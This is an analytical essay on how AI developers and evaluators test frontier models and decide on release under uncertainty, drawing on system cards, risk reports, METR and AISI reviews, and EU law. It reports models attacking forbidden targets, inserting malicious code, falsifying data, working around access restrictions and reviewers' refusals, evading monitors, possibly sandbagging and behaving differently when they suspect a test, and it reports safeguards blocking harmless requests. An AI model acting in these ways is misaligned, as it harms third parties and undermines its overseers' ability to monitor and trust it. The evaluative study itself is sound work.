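Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, possibly in part because it more often suspected it was being tested.

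These results are a reason not to treat answers to direct questions as evidence of what an agent will do during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to answering questions than to such tasks, though they lacked the training details to check this.

### OpenAI's test for a repeat

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest problems to build the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets 56% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the targets were services where OpenAI had planted a second copy of the answer, and attacking them was easier than solving the assigned problem. Astra never tried to attack them, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

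OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but didn't build training exercises to match this test. If so, Astra's result is better evidence of a general improvement than it would be after training on similar decoys. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. Even for exercises like these, a run with no attacks only puts an upper bound on the attack rate.

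AISI tested the same models in a different simulation, also based on recent incidents. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) created 100 scenarios in which an agent had failed at a hacking exercise and discovered that it seemed to have internet access. They ran each scenario five times and recorded whether the model tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project. Astra did so in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%, although Astra had looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's test.

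The table compares the two models on AISI's test and on several in OpenAI's system card, including one by the safety lab Apollo Research. The tests of restrictions and the hacking exercises ran without the products' full safeguards.

| Misbehaviour the testers looked for | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking planted services around a hacking exercise | 56% | 0% |
| Getting around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
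| Working around access restrictions in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Causing unintended harm in adversarial office tasks, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research project (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Inserting malicious code into an outside project (AISI) | 6% | 29% |

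Six of the seven results favour Astra, which is fairly good evidence that it misbehaves less often than Sol in many settings. The simulated coding work deserves particular weight because OpenAI based it on 54,218 real tasks from its own staff. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol in that work. The exception was the kind of action that caused the most serious part of AISI's incident, so a developer who used the overall pattern to predict Astra's behaviour in AISI's scenarios would have worried about the wrong model.

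Both models may also have reacted to signs that the situations weren't real. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks, since a model might see no harm in attacking a simulated person. They still consider the behaviour concerning, and Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated during AISI's incident. A model that recognises a test can also look better than it is. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

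### From one incident to the next

If a model fails a test based on a known incident, the developer knows that the problem remains, and if a new model passes where the old one failed, something has improved. But to claim that the new model will also avoid the next incident, the developer has to show that the test captures what caused the behaviour and that the next incident will have the same cause.

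The rate of misbehavior in such a test is a poor guide to how often an incident will happen. Sol attacked the planted services in more than half of OpenAI's runs but misbehaved in only one of its 35 runs at AISI. OpenAI deliberately chose nearly impossible problems and put an easier target beside them, whereas AISI did not set out to tempt the models it tested.

Small changes to the instructions can affect behaviour as much as a change of model. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This suggests that unclear limits contributed to the behaviour, and that clearer limits reduce it but don't eliminate it.

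A model's behavior can also depend on where the test starts. GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in the subset of AISI's 100 scenarios it was tested on. But it often attacked when Järviniemi and colleagues started it at a point where Mythos 5 had already planned the attack. Tests in which a model starts the task itself may therefore miss what it does when it takes over another agent's work.

Evaluators could learn more by varying the suspected causes one at a time: how hard the task is, whether the agent can succeed within the rules, how clearly the instructions set limits, and what the agent has already done. They could also test the same pressures in other settings, such as an accounting task that an agent can't finish without records it has no permission to open. If a model behaves well across all these variations, a developer has more reason to expect it to behave well in a new setting.

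Evaluators could also use recorded incidents to check whether a test predicts behavior outside it. For example, they could build a test from the Hugging Face case alone, use it to predict which models would misbehave under the conditions at AISI, and compare the predictions with what happened there. But too few incidents have been recorded so far for many checks of this kind, and nearly all of them come from hacking exercises, so even a successful prediction would be weak evidence of how an agent that manages a hospital's records would behave.

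## What can be concluded once models pass every test?

An inability argument depends on the model failing capability tests, but the strongest models now often pass nearly every one available.

The argument assumes that a dangerous model would pass, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Similarly, someone who fails a written driving test isn't ready to drive, but many people who pass it aren't ready either.

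How much a pass shows depends on how many models without the capability would also pass. With H for the claim that the model has it, the rule for updating the odds is:

odds of H after a pass = odds of H before × P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model can automate AI research, and a model with that ability would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If only 5% of models without the ability would pass, a pass raises the chance to about 69%. If 90% of them would pass, a pass raises it only to about 11%. In the second case, the pass doesn't prove the model is dangerous, but the developer also doesn't get the reassurance of a failed test, which would have lowered the chance to about 1%.

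As models improve, benchmarks tend to move from the first case to the second. A saturated test also hides further progress, since models that score 98% and 99% may differ greatly on harder work.

### Anthropic's case in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers what could happen if AI models took over research and development. One country might gain an overwhelming technological lead, or AI might advance too fast for anyone to manage the risks. The assessment focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

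| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Reported as nobody thinking it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
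| Comparison of progress from model to model | Fairly steady over about a year, with low confidence |

The person who designed the tests set the 0.6 limit by judgement. Opus 4.6 was only just above it, but that was enough to stop Anthropic from using the result to rule out the ability.

Anthropic still concluded that the model was far from able to automate all of its research, and that the risk of catastrophe was "very low". Although the model had passed the tests, staff reported that it couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week, revise its plans well when it learned something new, or set priorities without knowing more about the organisation. Short, well-defined tests are unlikely to reveal these weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged that concrete evaluations were making its conclusion harder to demonstrate.

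### What 16 colleagues could show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in the spring. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show this. With that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

Much of the criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns Anthropic's staff survey. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 2% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 45%. Staff also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether to rule out the capability, which may have encouraged lower estimates.

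Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. It would not have revealed whether any of the other 11 had misread the threshold as harder than it was.

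One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering something else, but METR objected to counting the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

METR also had objections that a better survey wouldn't have answered. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for instance by doing the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. And Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as energy and weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

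METR accepted the low-risk conclusion partly because of its own evaluations and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. The evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can support the conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time.

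### Less confidence in August

By Anthropic's next report, its strongest models included Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model it didn't plan to release. Anthropic says its confidence is lower because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company now rated the risk from automated AI research as "low" (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

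Anthropic had also introduced a harder test called CoBench, in which a model must diagnose the underlying causes of problems from the company's own work that staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

These scores leave room to detect improvement, but it is hard to tell from them how far a model is from full automation. Anthropic had excluded the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. If those had made up half of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, it would have solved about 81% of the whole set. The 85% mark may allow for the exclusion, but nobody can check it against a model that has replaced the staff. Diagnosing a known problem is also only one part of research, and it doesn't test whether a model can choose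 problems worth studying.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. The company treats this as an early warning of a much larger acceleration, not as a catastrophe in itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report said AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

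METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR also estimated the pace of improvement from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, including about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

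If we apply that 80% to the extra progress, the pace due to AI alone is:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.44 at the top, so the estimate isn't precise enough to show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two. The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Using models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's lowered the central figure from 1.9 to 1.4.

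Readers can't examine much of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if faster AI progress is itself dangerous, but the redactions mean outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

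### METR's October review of misalignment

The August report also rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because of greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents.

One of those arguments was the inability claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to hide their actions from monitors or to reason about a harmful plan without writing any of it down. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of the assessment that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

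In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

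If a low risk rating rests mainly on models' limited ability, it becomes less secure with each more capable model. Saturated tests add to this problem because they may not show when models have improved enough to warrant a higher rating.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but didn't redact anything, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. The company has since announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.

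### From ruling out capabilities to rating overall risk

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic assessed whether it could rule out a dangerous capability in each new model. When it could no longer rule out a dangerous biological weapons capability in Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards. It could still rule out that capability in the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the lighter safeguards.

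Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, then rates the overall risk. Anthropic attributes the change mainly to competition rather than to saturated tests, arguing that a developer that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone.

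An overall assessment suits a period when models pass most tests. A model could pass every biology test and still pose little risk if its safeguards are good, and a report limited to capabilities would omit those safeguards. But the new format makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company accountable. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so it is unclear which findings would require a different rating.

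Changing the format also didn't remove the need for inability arguments. In February, Anthropic based its rating for automated research on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and considered that sufficient for the time being.

### Helping experts or replacing them

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February wording, a model would meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" a threat actor, such as a moderately well-funded team with expert support, to make and use a weapon far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the revised wording, a model meets it if it can, in effect, "substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a project needs.

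There is a good case that this is a clarification. A model that summarises papers or fixes an analysis script helps almost any scientist, and an evaluator can't tell from the word "significantly" how much help is too much. Replacing an expert is a more definite standard, because evaluators can give specialists and a model the same harmless design problem and compare the results. Mowshowitz criticises the change but accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario. He also worries less about general speed-ups than about enabling people to do something they couldn't do before.

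There is also a strong case that the new wording changes the threshold. A model that replaces a scarce expert surely provides significant help, but a model can provide significant help without replacing anyone. For example, a model that doubles the number of designs a team's existing experts can evaluate in a year could meet the old threshold but not the new one. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording excludes routes to harm like this, and argues that companies should face a much higher bar for changing a threshold when a model is close to it.

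These two views are compatible, because the new wording is both clearer and harder to meet. Learning that a model hasn't reached the revised threshold therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who was worried about the original one. The practical difference may have been small so far, since Anthropic already applies strict filters to biological requests.

### Harder tests

Once models saturate a test, adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, although a harder test is the most obvious replacement. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic and still needed a questionnaire, an interview with Anthropic staff and its own tests.

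By September 23, METR had also evaluated Mythos 5.2 with a version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with results that evaluators can check, largely because of its strong result in this contest. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Because the contest has a clear target, its results can't show whether a model would handle the ambiguous work that staff had named as a weakness of Opus 4.6.

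Harder tests may not stay difficult for long either. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents could already complete some tasks that would take people weeks. In cybersecurity, models beat AISI's Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it.

### Staff judgement

People who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that no test covers. METR recommends surveying more of them, wording the questions neutrally, recording how much each person has used the model, and either offering an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

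Even a well-designed survey measures what people believe, and METR's experiments on programmers' productivity have made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. In Anthropic's February survey, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between jobs, but it makes the median of 100% a poor basis for a claim about the whole company. Staff also have to guess what the model could do with better tools than those they have tried. By August, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers thought a model might be able to replace junior employees within several months. A developer that treated the February answers as reassuring should give these later views similar weight.

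### Productivity data

Records of work don't rely on people's opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed wouldn't make research eight times as fast. If coding takes up a share c of a project and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

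1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If c is 50% and s is 8, the project is about 1.8 times as fast. If c is 80%, it is about 3.3 times as fast. The same coding data could therefore put a company above or below a threshold of two. Kwa, a METR researcher who has analysed what the eightfold figure implies for research, notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

METR's estimate of the pace of progress measures results more directly, but it relies on benchmark scores. If those benchmarks saturate, the estimate could miss an acceleration. It could also exaggerate one if a developer trains its models for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks.

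### Observed use

The absence of reports that a model has automated a field of research is evidence that it lacks the ability only to the extent that people would have noticed. Suppose that if a model had the ability, there would be an 80% chance of the public hearing about it within six months of release. Six months without reports would then be five times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. If the chance of hearing about it were only 10%, the absence of reports would be just 1.1 times as likely, which is almost no evidence.

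The second figure may be more accurate for a model that a company uses only internally, and even the company may miss things. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Use can also be observed only after someone has started using the model, and a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It calls for collecting other indicators more systematically and for transparency rules to make them available, because the public now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

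## How should a release be decided when the tests leave doubt?

Better evidence can reduce doubt about a model, but developers usually have to decide whether to release it while some doubt remains. A sensible decision then depends on how likely the harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can release a model now, or delay it and fix any problem first. Let D be the cost of the delay, H the cost of the feared harm, and p the chance that releasing now would cause that harm. If the delay would prevent the harm, releasing now is worthwhile only when:

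p × H < D

If a delay costs $500 million and a cyberattack would do $500 billion of damage, the harm is 1,000 times as costly as the delay, so p has to be below 0.1%.

Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 10 of them. It would also clear 855 of the 950 safe models. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore:

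10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

The clean result has cut the chance that the model is dangerous by about three quarters. But if a dangerous model were certain to cause the harm, the expected loss from releasing this one would still be nearly 12 times the loss from delaying it.

Most of the inputs are guesses. Reasonable people could disagree widely about the 5%. The developer can check the 90% against older models that the public has used for years without such harm. The 80% is harder to check, because that requires models known to be dangerous. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

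| Changed input | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 30% |
| 1% chance of danger before the test | 0.2% | 7% |
| 20% chance of danger before the test | 5.3% | 67% |
| Test catches 50% of dangerous models | 2.8% | 21% |
| Test catches 99% of dangerous models | 0.06% | 34% |
| Test clears 50% of safe models | 2.1% | 8% |
| Test clears 99% of safe models | 1.1% | 81% |

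A single test must catch at least about 98.3% of dangerous models to bring the chance below 0.1%. Three clean results from independent tests as good as the original would also be enough, but tests that overlook the same threat aren't independent.

The ratio of the harm's severity to the loss from delay matters just as much. With the original inputs, a clean result justifies release if this ratio is below about 86. Nobody can accurately estimate the severity of a catastrophe, so a developer should check whether its decision would stay the same if the ratio were ten times higher or lower.

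The example also assumes that a dangerous model always causes the harm and that delay always prevents it. We can relax both assumptions by writing the condition for release as:

d × s × r × H < D

Here d is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the chance that a dangerous model causes the harm despite its safeguards, and r is the share of that risk that a delay removes. If safeguards keep s to 5%, a clean result is enough to justify release, because the chance of harm is then about 0.06% (1.2% × 5%), below the acceptable 0.1%. If other companies will soon release similar models, r might be only a tenth, which raises the acceptable chance of harm to 1%. Both s and r are hard to estimate, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose favourable values.

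### How OpenAI assessed Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary test results and expert assessments for Astra, its unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting to find out, OpenAI tightened network restrictions and the protection of the model's weights, began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, and paused Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

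The standard benchmarks could not settle the question. OpenAI had retired two older ones because its models already scored near the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw from memory instead.

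OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra couldn't have done this from memory, but the test gave it the starting flaws, whereas the threshold concerns a model that finds them without help.

The expert-led assessments came closer. Specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from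 an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. These two assessments were the strongest link between the benchmark scores and that conclusion, because Astra found unknown flaws in real, hardened software and exploited them without guidance. Irregular's tests gave some support for the further inference that Astra could do this in "many" critical systems. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included finding unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

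The inference was reasonable given the consequences of a mistake. If Astra couldn't attack many such systems, OpenAI had imposed unnecessary safeguards. But underestimating Astra could have given anyone with a subscription a powerful hacking tool.

### What OpenAI inferred about the safeguards

Once OpenAI had decided that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, d in the formula was close to 1. If severe harm were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and a delay would remove the whole risk, the safeguards would have to keep the chance of severe harm below 0.1%. OpenAI published no estimate of that chance. It wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released Astra on September 3.

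The published evidence came mainly from jailbreak tests. With its outer layers of protection switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests written to defeat refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. An AI attacker that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of the prompts, so the result is some evidence of how Astra handles new attacks. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms could see how different safeguards responded to their attempts, and they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

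From this, OpenAI had to infer that future attackers would not find a reusable jailbreak, or that it would notice and fix one before anyone did severe damage. It also had to infer that its protections would recognise an attack they had split into innocent-looking requests across several accounts.

The safeguards against Astra acting on its own required another inference. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss something or react too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to hide what it was doing. OpenAI's argument therefore relies partly on evidence that Astra rarely tries to misbehave.

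Even this release depended on some reassuring test results. OpenAI found that Astra had not reached the Critical level for biology or the High level for AI self-improvement. Astra stayed below the indicative thresholds on all four of the newest biology tests for the Critical level, but OpenAI said three of those thresholds were difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also found that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on a test. It learned this by telling Astra to underperform, not by observing it do so unprompted, but the finding still makes the low scores weaker evidence that Astra lacks these capabilities.

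OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a longer internal report, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The internal report includes details that could help attackers, which is a good reason not to publish it, but without it outsiders can't fully check the judgment on which the release depended.

### Claude Opus 4 and precaution without proof

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks related to weapons, including obtaining a virus. Some outside testers also said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested.

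These results didn't show that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company wanted practice with the protections before it was sure it needed them, and might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

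The precaution was fairly cheap. Filters read requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The filters added a moderate amount of computing, and Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate questions. Suppose such protections cost a twentieth as much as a delay and prevent 90% of the harm. At a cost ratio of 1,000, they are worthwhile if the chance of harm without them is above:

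0.05 / (0.9 × 1,000) ≈ 0.006%

A developer can conclude that a model's risk is above 0.006% without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can still release the model, as long as the protections work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took precautions when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI held Astra back until it had more evidence and stronger safeguards. Anthropic had prepared its protections in advance, so it could release Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold. But it still had to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the next, more serious threshold, which would have required stronger protections.

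### Other ways to act under doubt

A developer can build a safety margin into a test by lowering the score that triggers a warning. In the worked example, suppose a lower threshold lets the test catch 95% of dangerous models but clear only 70% of safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result then falls from 1.2% to about 0.4%. The margin helps when testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities, but not when the test measures the wrong ability.

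Staged access limits who can exploit a mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that short leaves little time to learn from how people use the model. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities further, offering them to a small group of testers before opening them to more defenders.

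Vetted early users are also a poor sample of the people who will later attack the safeguards, so a lack of reported misuse among them is weak evidence about how others will behave. They can still reveal faults in the product and cases where the safeguards block legitimate work, and the developer can fix these problems before millions of people have access.

Monitoring after release suits misuse that takes many conversations over several weeks. It is less useful against an attack that takes an hour, because the developer has little time to respond.

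Delay is worth little unless the developer uses the time for more tests or better safeguards. OpenAI used some of its time to move Astra's training into more secure environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, besides the two-week training pause, the company put a longer hold on its largest planned run and added monitoring that used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. A developer that includes such delays and extra computing in D can compare them with the risk they remove.

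### What false alarms cost

In the original example, the test flags 135 of the 1,000 models, and 95 of those are safe. About 70% of its warnings are therefore false alarms, even though it clears nine out of ten safe models. The stricter version misses two or three dangerous models instead of ten, but it delays 285 safe ones.

If missing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the stricter test is clearly better. Its extra delays would stop being worthwhile only if missing the model were less than about 26 times as bad as a delay. That might well be the case for a model that occasionally gives bad investment advice.

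Delaying a release also delays the good people could do with the model. Security staff use models like Astra to find flaws before criminals do, so holding one back can leave systems open to attack. Safeguards also block some good uses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Defenders often write a trial exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the looser settings for approved defenders.

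Stricter protection can also block people with harmless questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests may also lead the public to distrust evaluators when a real danger appears. The worked example leaves this out because it treats each decision separately. If people ignore the tenth warning because the first nine seemed false, a strict test could prevent less harm than a lenient one.

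However, false warnings are hard to identify. If a company restricts a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless or the restrictions may have worked. Companies can protect their credibility by stating how likely they think the danger is, because "we cannot rule it out" could describe a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and the public should react differently to each. They can also state which result would lead them to lift the restrictions.

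### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the evidence behind these decisions. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. The chairs of the Act's code of practice explain on the same site that the law presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A low benchmark score therefore doesn't automatically exempt a model above that threshold.

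The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Evaluations are one part of the analysis, alongside records of past incidents, models of how harm could happen, estimates of the risk and monitoring after release.

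The code also has requirements for the tests themselves:

- Testers must use elicitation methods that minimise the chance of missing an ability or of the model deceiving them, and that match what likely attackers could do, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises.
- Evaluations should meet scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the company should include appropriate safety margins, according to a template that METR (2025) drew up from the code.
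- Qualified outside evaluators must assess the model, unless the company has already shown that it is comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out these exceptions.

External validity is the requirement most relevant to generalizing from tested tasks to untested ones. A company can't meet it just by showing that it ran a benchmark correctly.

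Even so, the code sets no figure like the 0.1% in the worked example. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to proceed. It must give the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and report what it has done. Following the code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

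### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the same test result can lead to different decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. The model with a clean test result still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If critics have to show that it is probably dangerous, the developer can release it. If the developer has to show that the chance of harm is below 0.1%, it must hold the model back or add safeguards.

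European law makes the developer largely responsible for producing the evidence and justifying the decision. Signatories of the code also accept that precaution is particularly important where poor data prevent a complete assessment. They must generally use state-of-the-art methods unless they can show that a simpler one conclusively rules out the risk. But the developer is also the first to judge whether its evidence is good enough.

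The standard of proof for a decision should depend partly on whether the developer can reverse it. It makes sense to require little evidence of danger before adding a filter that takes little effort to add and can be removed later, but very strong evidence of safety before publishing weights that nobody can recall. A single standard for every decision would work badly. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model is safe would block almost every release, because no finite set of tests can provide that proof. Letting developers ignore every unproven danger would mean that they applied safeguards only after a disaster.

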